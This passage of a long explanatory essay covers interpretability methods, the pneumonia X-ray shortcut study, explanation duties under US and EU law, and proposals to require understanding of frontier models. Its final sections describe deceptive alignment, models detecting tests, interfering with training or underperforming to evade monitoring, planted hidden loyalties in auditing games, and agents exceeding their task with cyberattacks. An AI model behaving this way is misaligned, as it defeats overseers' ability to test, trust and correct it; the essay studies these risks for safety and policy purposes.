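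A worse problem arises if τ can be any function. Suppose the first layer of an accurate classifier only copies the pixels. Some function takes the pixels of any photograph and returns 1 if the photograph shows a wolf. With that function as τ, the layer passes the test, because copying its activations from a photograph of a wolf into another run makes the network answer "wolf". The researcher would conclude that the layer represents wolves, although the wolf detection happens entirely in τ. Sutter and colleagues (2025), whom Lan and colleagues also cite, argue on theoretical grounds that causal abstraction is too permissive to be informative when τ is unrestricted.

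### Restrictions, baselines and plural explanations

The obvious fix is to restrict τ, for instance to weighted sums of activations. That would exclude the copied pixels, since no weighted sum of pixels reliably recognises wolves, but would still allow h₁ + h₂. The restriction is also an assumption about how networks store information. Fel and colleagues' circle of curve angles, for example, doesn't fit along a single direction, so a researcher who allowed only one weighted sum would miss most of it.

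Another remedy is to run the same analysis on a network that can't contain the proposed mechanism. Lan and colleagues recommend random networks and scrambled labels, as in the randomisation test for heat maps. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues similarly recommend treating an explanation as a statistical hypothesis, reporting its uncertainty and testing it against explicit alternatives. A random network is a weak alternative, because an explanation can fit the trained network better just by reflecting something about training. Wu and colleagues' clock was a stronger alternative because it was a trained, accurate network that couldn't contain exact cosets.

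One can also accept that several explanations are valid and choose between them on other grounds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat the group dispute as a choice between rival scientific theories. They call the two mechanisms mutually inconsistent, which overstates the conflict that Wu and colleagues resolved. They favour explanations that unify separate observations and that no small change can improve. They formalise the second criterion as the logarithm of the probability that the explanation gives to the data, minus the explanation's complexity. Adding an exception for each awkward result makes an explanation more accurate but also more complex. They acknowledge that different measures of simplicity can rank the same explanations differently.

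Accepting several explanations may be harmless for a scientist who wants to know how a network can detect wolves, but it is riskier for someone who wants to stop a network from using a shortcut. In the example with two identical units, deleting one circuit would leave the behaviour intact, so that person needs to know whether there are valid explanations besides the one they found.

Stander and colleagues warn that the evidence for a circuit's role in a larger network is "fundamentally observational and correlational" until researchers have tested it. Interventions can show that a part matters, but they don't by themselves show what it represents. Researchers infer that a unit tracks the position of a card, or detects a dog's head, from the inputs that activate it, and the clock results show that a wrong inference can be consistent with the results of several interventions. Researchers could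 check all 14,400 inputs to the card networks and still disagreed about the algorithm. They can check only a sample of the inputs to an image classifier, so the meaning they give to a unit depends partly on correlation, even when the evidence for its effect on the label doesn't. The interpretation of the curve detectors depends less on correlation because the weights themselves have the shape of a curve.

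## What the law asks now: X-ray classifiers and refused loans

Specialists needed three papers to work out how networks with 128 internal units multiply permutations. Larger models already influence who gets treated and who gets a loan. The law requires the people who sell or use these models to account for them in some way, but what they must provide varies a lot from rule to rule. Patients mainly need an X-ray classifier to be right, while someone refused a loan also needs to know the reason for the refusal.

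### Pneumonia or the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a convolutional network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, then tested it on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied none of the training images. Their 158,323 X-rays came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The classifier had about 7 million weights and biases, roughly as many as InceptionV1.

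They measured performance by AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A network trained on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the same two places and 0.815 on patients in Indiana. For each test, the researchers set the threshold so that the network caught about 95% of pneumonia cases or slightly more. At that setting, it correctly cleared 71% of the patients without pneumonia at the training hospitals, but only 23% in Indiana.

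The 0.931 is also odd because the same network did worse on each hospital's patients alone, with an AUC of 0.733 for NIH and 0.805 for Mount Sinai. It did better on the combined set because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of NIH's, so knowing where an X-ray came from was a strong clue to the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients only by hospital would give an AUC of 0.861.

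A rough calculation gives the same figure. At those rates, Mount Sinai supplies about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the mixed test set, and NIH supplies about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia. If we pick one X-ray of each kind at random, the chance that the pneumonia case comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH is 0.92 × 0.80 = 0.736, and the program ranks these pairs correctly. The chance of the reverse, which it gets wrong, is 0.08 × 0.20 = 0.016. In the remaining 0.248, both X-rays come from the same place, so the program can only guess and gets half of these pairs right. The total is 0.736 + 0.124 = 0.86.

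AUC ≈ 0.736 + 0.248/2 = 0.86

A network can use this clue only if X-rays show where they come from. To test this, the researchers trained a separate network to identify the source, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. Part of the evidence was the metal token that technicians place in a corner of the picture to mark left or right. Cropping out the token wouldn't have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence.

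The second network shows that the clue was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. An experiment on the training data provides better evidence. The researchers assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each source, with a pneumonia rate of 5% in each group. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two sources.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
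|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on patients from the training hospitals and the worse it did on patients in Indiana. This is causal evidence that the network used a shortcut, and the researchers got it without examining any of its units.

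The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 makes the original network look worse than it was. It was trained at both places and still did better in Indiana than the networks trained at only one, which had AUCs of 0.725 and 0.756 there. The shortcut seems mainly to have inflated its score on X-rays from the places where it was trained. The 0.815 also has a wide margin of error, from 0.745 to 0.885, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases.

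Training and testing at a single hospital wouldn't remove the problem. Another network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without a mistake. Among patients X-rayed with portable scanners, pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers learned only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that one stored its images with black and white reversed. They noticed this by looking through the pictures by hand.

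### What regulators require of an X-ray classifier

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the sale of such classifiers. A typical regulation, 21 CFR 892.2080, covers software that moves urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's queue. It requires the maker to describe the algorithm, including its inputs, outputs and main components, and to report how it performed in tests the maker specified in advance. The test images must include enough cases from important subgroups, including subgroups that differ in how the images were taken. The labelling must cover the patients and equipment the software is meant for, its test results and its known limitations.

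A maker can describe the main components without knowing what any unit detects, just as Szegedy and colleagues described InceptionV1's 22 layers. The rest of the evidence comes from inputs and outputs. The subgroup requirement is a sensible response to the kind of problem Zech and colleagues found. Separate results for each scanner or department can expose a network that does well only on the combined data, provided the maker or the FDA knows which subgroups to separate.

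In 2021 the FDA and its counterparts in Canada and Britain also published ten nonbinding guiding principles for good machine learning practice. One is that developers should keep test data independent of training data, taking patients, image acquisition and site into account. The test that gave 0.931 used new patients from the same two sites, so it would fall short. Other principles cover clear information for users, monitoring after release, and the joint performance of the doctor and the software, which can differ from the software's performance alone.

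The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to requiring understanding. It treats an X-ray classifier as high-risk if EU medical device law requires an outside body to assess it. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the maker to design a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is whoever uses the system professionally, in this case the hospital.

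"Interpret" could mean two things here. A hospital that receives a score of 0.8 may want to know how many patients with that score turn out to have pneumonia, or why the network gave this patient 0.8. The first question calls for input-output evidence, and the answer can depend on the hospital. Zech and colleagues found that the relation between predicted risk and the actual rate of pneumonia changed drastically from one hospital to another.

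The required content of the instructions for use points towards the first meaning. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks and, where appropriate, its performance on particular groups and details of the data. Only one item explicitly concerns explanation. It requires the maker to describe, "where applicable", the system's capabilities "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output". A maker whose classifier offers no explanations could argue that it has nothing to describe.

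*Article 14* of the same European Commission text covers the people who oversee the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, notice when it malfunctions, and override or stop it. They must also remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated answers, and be able "to correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output", taking into account the interpretation tools available.

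Those tools could one day include circuit-level explanations. For now, a hospital is more likely to get a heat map, and the article sets no test of whether the map matches what the network computes. A court could hold that nobody can interpret an output "correctly" using a misleading map. That ruling would require tools to be faithful to the network, but checking a tool's claims by changing the image and recording the score might well satisfy the requirement.

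None of this applies to X-ray classifiers yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The requirements now apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring. Makers of X-ray classifiers must already meet the EU's medical device rules, which require clinical evidence.

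The Omnibus could also weaken Articles 13 and 14 for medical devices. It allows the European Commission to limit them where product law already gives equivalent protection, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify when. Classifiers already on the market by August 2028 remain exempt until their makers significantly change the design. Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. So in 2031 a private clinic could still be using a classifier that never had to meet either article.

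### Aspirin and chest tubes

The philosopher Alex John London thinks medicine is right to ask for proof of performance first. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and that nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Medicine accepts such treatments because trials show they work. Some other treatments had a convincing theory behind them but turned out to be useless or harmful. London would hold classifiers to the same standard and allow them only for tasks on which someone has verified their accuracy.

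Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion by examining how explanations fail, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. If a heat map marks part of a lung, the doctor still doesn't know whether the network responded to a cloudy patch, the outline of the heart or some trace of the scanner. The doctor will probably assume it was the cloudy patch, because that is what a doctor would look for. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation instead, including at other hospitals. They still think explanations can help developers and auditors look for faults.

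London's comparison supports a stricter test than a score on stored X-rays. A drug trial randomly assigns patients to receive the drug or not, then compares their outcomes. The equivalent for a classifier would compare patients whose doctors use it with patients whose doctors don't. A result from one hospital is also less informative about the next for a classifier than for a drug, because a pill's ingredients stay the same while the images a classifier receives change with the scanner, the settings and the software that stores them. This is a difference of degree, since drugs can also work differently in new groups of patients.

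The usual reply to both papers is that shortcuts survive validation. This is true of validation on similar data, as the 0.931 score shows. Ghassemi and colleagues could answer that this is why they ask for tests on data from elsewhere, and testing on the Indiana X-rays did reveal a problem.

Zech and colleagues describe a harder case. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and many X-rays of collapsed lungs in the NIH collection show the tube. A network could learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. Doctors everywhere use these tubes, so the network could pass its tests however many hospitals were included. If 80% of patients with a collapsed lung at each hospital already had a tube, a network that detected only tubes would find those patients and miss all the untreated ones, who are the only patients whose doctors don't already know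 about the collapse.

Someone who suspects that an X-ray classifier relies on chest tubes to detect collapsed lungs can test it on patients without tubes, or paint the tubes out of the images. Neither test requires looking inside the network. A circuit-level explanation would be most useful when nobody suspects the problem, because it might show a tube detector feeding into the score for "collapsed lung". But researchers have explained at most a few percent of the best-studied image classifier, so no hospital can expect such an explanation soon.

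Even with a circuit-level explanation, a hospital would struggle to judge it. Lan and colleagues report that findings from mechanistic interpretability go largely unused in medical AI because the people who might rely on them can't certify that the findings are valid. Zech and colleagues write that an older ideal of transparency in medical statistics, identifying every variable in a model and publishing its coefficients, is incompatible with deep learning. A company could publish a network's 7 million weights, but doctors would learn nothing from them.

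Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) say in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, and has little use for a list of pixels or a statement that two layers interact. Finding out whether it depends on those features doesn't require a full circuit, and well-chosen experiments on images could often be enough. The paper also points out that most interpretability methods need access to a model's weights, which the owners of proprietary models don't usually share. A rule requiring circuit-level explanations of medical classifiers would have to place the duty on the maker, because the hospital often couldn't produce them.

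### A refused loan in the United States

A test on thousands of past applicants may show that a lender's model is accurate overall, but it doesn't explain why the lender turned down a particular applicant. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled refused applicants to a statement of reasons since the 1970s, long before neural networks made those reasons difficult to give. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the statement "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". A lender can't just tell an applicant that her score was too low or that she didn't meet its internal standards.

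Under the official commentary on the regulation, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, and doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, according to the commentary. But the lender must give the real reasons, even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with repaying a loan. If the age of a car led to the refusal, for example, the lender must disclose it.

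For a traditional scoring system, which adds up points, the commentary suggests two ways to find the principal reasons for a refusal. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. In this made-up example, an applicant needs 110 points and gets 75.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
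|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 45 | 15 | 50 | 20 |
| Existing debt | 20 | 40 | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| Time in present job | 25 | 30 | 5 | 30 | 5 |

The first method gives existing debt as the main reason the lender refused her, and the second gives payment history. The commentary accepts both methods. So the "principal reason" depends partly on whom the lender compares her with, even when the model is simple enough to work through by hand.

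A neural network doesn't give each factor a fixed number of points that the lender can compare, because the effect of one factor can depend on the others. The lender can still change an entry in the application, run the model again and see whether the decision changes, but this works only if the lender chooses the changes well. Suppose a network approves only people who have both low debt and a good payment history. If an applicant has neither, improving one entry at a time changes nothing, and a careless lender would conclude that neither factor mattered, even though improving both at once would get the application approved.

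The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the regulation, addressed complex models in two circulars. According to the first, from 2022, lenders may not use an algorithm so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons for refusing someone. According to a footnote, methods that explain a model after the fact only approximate it, so the lender must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret. In the second circular, from 2023, the bureau warns lenders against just ticking the closest reason on its sample form. If a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of particular purchases, "purchasing history" is probably too vague a reason.

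The footnote in effect requires explanations to be faithful, which is stricter than anything in the rules for X-ray classifiers. But it doesn't require circuit-level explanations, since a lender can check a claimed reason by changing the relevant entry.

The circulars have less authority than the regulation. They set out the bureau's reading of the law, and the bureau can withdraw them without passing a new rule, as it did with 67 other guidance documents and similar statements in May 2025. Lenders would gain little if the bureau withdrew these two, because the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, and neither makes an exception for complicated models.

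### The same refusal in Europe

In the EU, Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles a refused loan applicant to "meaningful information about the logic involved" if the decision was fully automated and has serious effects. A bank can't avoid this duty merely by having an employee send the refusal letter. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score.

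For years lawyers disagreed about whether "the logic involved" meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result. The Court answered in February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result.

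The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. The Court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation meets this requirement. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's straightforward explanation, the complete record of a network's arithmetic, would therefore fail even though it is perfectly accurate. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different data about her would have led to a different result.

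For example, suppose a lender's model scores applicants by subtracting twice their debt from their income, and approves anyone who scores at least €20,000. An applicant with an income of €30,000 and a debt of €8,000 scores €14,000 and is refused. The lender could tell her that either an income of €36,000 or a debt of €5,000 would have been enough. It could find these figures by running the model with different inputs, even if the model were a network with millions of weights.

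The Court's suggestion doesn't fully match its main requirement. Networks A and C, the toy wolf detectors, give the same output on all four simple pictures but compute it differently. If a lender used network C and described it as A, its statements about those four cases would all be correct, but A isn't the procedure "actually applied". The Court probably didn't have such cases in mind. By accepting statements about how the result would change, it allowed lenders to meet the duty with input-output evidence, at least where that evidence is accurate for the person concerned.

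If the company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the applicant may see. An expert advising a judge could therefore get a far more technical account than the applicant does.

The AI Act adds a separate right. *Article 86*, in the European Commission's text, lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She makes the demand to the deployer, here the lender, even if another company built the model.

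The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, and one category on that list is exempt. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* describes this category as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Credit scoring is on the list and isn't exempt. An X-ray classifier usually counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, but it isn't on the list, so a patient whose pneumonia was missed generally has no claim under this article.

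Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Someone refused a loan by a fully automated system would rely on the GDPR, so the new right matters most when an employee makes the final decision with a model's help. Then "the main elements of the decision" might include factors that weren't among the model's inputs, such as the employee's doubts about a document. The lender might explain the model's role simply by stating that its score accounted for most of the decision.

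*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer federation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. This is a reasonable test of whether an explanation is good enough. To challenge a refusal, for example, the applicant needs to know that the lender recorded a debt she has repaid, but not which units in the network responded to it.

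It is unclear when the right begins. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, written before the Omnibus, gives the date as 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus didn't change it. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that make a credit scoring system high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. A lender could plausibly argue that it doesn't have to explain its decisions until then. It could also cite the exemption for systems already on the market, which has no end date for private lenders as long as they don't substantially change their systems' design.

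All these rights concern one applicant at a time, and an accurate reason can still hide discrimination. Suppose a network infers an applicant's sex from the shops she uses and lowers her score because of it. A notice citing purchases at certain shops would be specific, and changing those purchases would change the result, but the notice wouldn't reveal the discrimination. Someone who examined the network might find units that respond to women's applications, and could then test how silencing them affects the score. A regulator could also discover the discrimination by comparing otherwise similar men and women, but only if it already suspected the problem.

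### The rules compared

Some of the answers in the last column are readings of the wording, because courts have ruled on only a few of these duties.

| Rule | What someone must explain or show | To whom | Is input-output evidence enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA rules for X-ray software | Measured performance, the algorithm's design, intended patients and equipment, and limitations | The FDA, and users through the labelling | Yes, with a description of the design |
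| AI Act, Article 13 (medical devices from August 2028) | How to interpret and use the output, with its accuracy and known risks | The hospital | Yes, on the most natural reading |
| AI Act, Article 14 (medical devices from August 2028) | Capacities and limitations, and how to interpret the output correctly | The staff who oversee the system | Probably |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The specific principal reasons for a refusal | The applicant | Yes, if it identifies the real reasons |
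| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The applicant, or an authority or court where trade secrets are at stake | Probably, since the Court suggests explaining how different data would have changed the result |
| AI Act, Article 86 (in practice perhaps from December 2027) | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | The applicant | Probably, with an account of what the lender's staff did |

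## Proposals to require understanding before release

A company can probably meet every duty in that table with input-output evidence. Some AI safety researchers think such evidence won't be enough for the most capable models, which are mostly language models and may be able to detect when someone is testing them. In 2023 one of these researchers, Evan Hubinger, proposed also requiring developers to show that they understand the models they build.

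### Models that behave well only when tested

In a July 2023 follow-up, *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Hubinger distinguishes capabilities evaluations from alignment evaluations. The former test whether a model could do something if it tried, such as copy itself and keep running without human help, while the latter test when it would try.

An image classifier gives a photograph the same scores in a test as in a hospital, but a language model's input can contain signs of a test, such as an implausible story or a suspiciously easy chance to cheat. A model that behaves well whenever it detects those signs will pass, much as a snow detector passes as a wolf detector when every wolf in the test set stands on snow. Hubinger worries most about deceptive alignment, in which a model has aims of its own and behaves well in tests so that it can pursue them later. In a footnote to his 2025 essay,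 Amodei compares looking for deceit by talking to a model with asking people whether they are terrorists, since the answers can be informative but are unreliable.

More tests help with failures that are merely rare. If a model misbehaves in one situation in a million, the chance of seeing it happen at least once in n random tests is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

which is about 1% for 10,000 tests and 63% for a million. But if the model misbehaves only outside tests, its failure rate in tests is zero, and no number of them will reveal the problem.

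Hubinger thinks a cautious model would have the advantage even if testers tried to make their tests indistinguishable from real use. He borrows an example from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody has found. Suppose a model behaves well until its input contains those primes. The model can check for them with a single multiplication, but no tester can write the input that would trigger the bad behavior. Someone who could read the model's internals might notice a part that multiplies numbers and compares the result with RSA-2048.

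Testers can also train a model on a task before testing it, which makes it harder for the model to hide what it can do. Hubinger lists what would have to go wrong for each kind of evaluation to give misleading results.

| Evaluation | What could make it misleading | What it can assess |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model as it is | The model recognises the test and changes its behaviour | Capabilities or alignment |
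| Train it on the task with rewards, then test it | The model never tries the action that would earn a reward, so training can't reinforce it | Mainly capabilities |
| Train it on examples like those in the test, then test it | The model interferes with its own training | Capabilities |
| Assess how well the developer understands it | Unknown | Alignment |

Hubinger thinks interfering with training on fixed examples would be very difficult, so he expects to be able to trust the third kind of evaluation for a long time. But when a model learns to design a weapon after training on weapon design, evaluators learn only that it can, not whether it would have done so unprompted. He can't yet name the weaknesses of the only kind of evaluation left for that question, and he lists its key assumption as a row of question marks.

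### Assessing the developer as well as the model

In an understanding-based evaluation, the developer has to show what sort of model its training produced and why, and the assessor judges whether the explanation is good enough to rule out danger.

In the follow-up, Hubinger sketches a deliberately simple scheme that ties the requirement to capability. A developer first estimates whether its next model could cause a catastrophe if it tried. If the model couldn't, the developer may train it. Otherwise, the developer needs good evidence that the model wouldn't try, and without that evidence it may not train anything larger. In 2023 Hubinger thought capabilities evaluations were mostly sufficient, because few models could do much harm even on purpose. That view is now harder to maintain. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes AI agents that carried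 out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task, in an episode involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

He would also keep behavioural tests, because they catch many ordinary failures and might produce the first clear case of a deceptive model, which researchers could then study in detail. He objects to relying on them alone, since developers would have little reason to look for deception if passing the tests counted as being safe.

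He would also accept a convincing argument about how training shaped the model, and says explicitly that he isn't asking for a standard based on mechanistic interpretability. For example, the design of a convolutional network is enough to rule out the position shortcut in the star and moon pictures. Nobody has an equally clear argument about a language model's aims, so in practice the developer would probably have to examine the model's internals.

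### Ways to measure understanding

Hubinger concedes that nobody knows how to prove that they understand a model. He wants a measure that doesn't favour one research method and gets more demanding as models become more capable. He also wants it to address the worst case, because an explanation can be right about nearly all inputs and miss the dangerous ones. He considers several candidates and finds each insufficient.

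Causal scrubbing tests an explanation by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. The explanation passes if the network still performs as well after the swaps. For example, one explanation of network C, the toy wolf detector, might be that it uses only h₁. If so, replacing h₂ with the value it has for a randomly chosen picture shouldn't matter. Any output above 0.5 counts as "wolf".

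| Picture | h₁ | Chance of a right answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Empty field | 0 | 75% |
| Snow, no wolf | 0 | 75% |
| Wolf, no snow | 0 | 25% |
| Wolf on snow | 1 | 100% |

The average is about 69%, compared with 100% for the intact network, so the claim fails. But if the researcher had used only the two snowy pictures, h₂ would have been 0 for both, the swap would have changed nothing, and the claim would have passed. Hubinger objects to this dependence on the chosen inputs. Using all the training data would help, but an average over it can still hide a rare failure.

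His other objection is that the method checks whether the named parts are sufficient, not whether they are necessary. Someone could claim that every unit in network C matters and that no two activations are interchangeable. The method would then allow no swaps, the network would run as usual, and the explanation would get a perfect score without explaining anything. The group that developed causal scrubbing replied that it was experimenting with two remedies: a penalty for larger explanations, and an opponent who tries to change the result using parts labelled unimportant in the explanation. These remedies would exclude the empty explanation but would not tell a regulator which inputs to use.

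One could instead ask developers to predict how their model will behave in new situations, since future behaviour is what everyone cares about. However, a developer could do well by training a second, similar model and watching what it does, without understanding either. Hubinger also sees no reason to expect that success on predictions a regulator can check will carry over to those it can't, such as what the model will do once it is sure that nobody is testing it.

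Another idea is to ask developers to fix a fault by only removing training data. If a classifier mislabels huskies on snow as wolves, its developer could add photographs of huskies on snow until the mistake stops, and still not know what caused it. Choosing which photographs to remove requires some idea of what the network learned from each. Retraining a leading model for every fault would be far too expensive, so the test would need a cheaper approximation. Hubinger wasn't sure what success would establish, and called the idea at most a possible part of a solution.

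He also suggests a weaker standard if AI advances slowly. Developers would have to explain each failure after it happens, and a record of always doing so might be good evidence that they could prevent a future one. But developers might not get the chance to learn from some failures.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden fault and others try to find it, a test similar to planting faults in image classifiers. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known example for language models in 2025. Amodei briefly describes an exercise of this kind at the company. A "red team" introduced a problem, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" investigated. More than one blue team succeeded, and some of those used interpretability tools productively. His account doesn't show whether those teams would have failed without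 the tools.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) have since made that comparison in a much larger game, *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, among them flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Each model learned its behaviour either from conversations that demonstrate it or from invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one of which worked better than the other. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour and training methods.

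The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the target and in most conditions had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool, in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the target continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
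| User persona sampling: the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the investigator supplies the first words of the target's reply | 51.6% |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering: an adjustment to the target's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the target's inputs and outputs. A second language model wrote a wide range of prompts for them, and without that help they did no better than chat.

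Tools that use the target's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. The rate stayed at about 34% for models trained on conversations, and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any of the models. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator sometimes ignored good evidence from a tool, mistook it for noise or failed to turn it into a hypothesis.

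These results are evidence against the assumption that access to a model's internals automatically improves an audit. They don't refute Hubinger, because the models had learned to deny the planted behaviours but not to stop them during testing, so the behaviours remained visible in ordinary scenarios. None of the tools produced a circuit-level explanation either. The scoring also gives an auditor who offers ten hypotheses, one of them right, more credit than a regulator would.

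Hubinger himself objects that an auditing game measures tools. A team that finds 40 of 56 planted faults has good tools, but it hasn't shown that it understands the model a company wants to release. The games also use artificial faults, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can vary a lot with how researchers plant a behaviour, and that success with planted behaviours may not transfer to those that arise naturally.

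### What the new laws on frontier models require

Legislators have meanwhile passed laws on frontier models, the most capable ones, without waiting for a way to measure understanding. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came first, in September 2025. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, large developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Act also protects employees who report violations. Civil penalties go up to $1 million, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation.

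A developer could fulfil all of these duties without knowing how its model works. The Act may still make interpretability binding indirectly. According to the bill digest on Plural Policy, a developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework, so if the framework promises an internal analysis before each release, the company presumably has to carry it out. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to leave out such a promise, since the company has no duty to do the analysis without it.

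Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom presented the Act as a blueprint for other states. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, write that the Act has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. They describe its approach as a response to the dilemma that acting early could entrench bad rules, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. The Act therefore lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check it.

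In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had supported all three state transparency laws (SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315), but that he no longer thought transparency was enough. He wants qualified third parties to test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government would be able to block a release if the risk was unacceptable. Companies would also have to secure their models against theft and report serious incidents promptly.

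The proposal does not require anyone to understand the model. If Hubinger is right, behavioural tests are weakest for the risk of loss of control, yet the proposal does not specify whether testers must examine the model's internals.

The essays that followed give interpretability a larger role, though mostly as a reason to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. According to the Indian Express, he expects the extra time to help interpretability, among other things. He also proposed embedded evaluators, outside teams with employee-like access who would check whether a company follows its stated practices and help assess its models and how it trains them.

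In the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei names five elements as a minimum for legislation and opposes broad federal preemption, which would override state laws.

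### What developers say about looking inside

Some companies already examine a model's internals before releasing it. Orgad and colleagues list among the practical successes of interpretability research Anthropic's analysis of internal activations during a 2025 safety audit of its model Claude. In his 2025 essay, Amodei expected formal tests of this kind to become a key part of how Anthropic decides whether to release its most capable models. He also set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems by 2027.

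A published analysis of this kind can still be unconvincing. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the risk report on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for giving fairly weak experimental evidence that the model couldn't evade monitoring. The model could plausibly often tell that it was being tested, so it might have deliberately underperformed. Redwood also called the auditing games cited in the report "not clearly representative". A company can't easily answer this objection by planting more faults for auditors to find, because planted faults may not resemble the ones to worry about.

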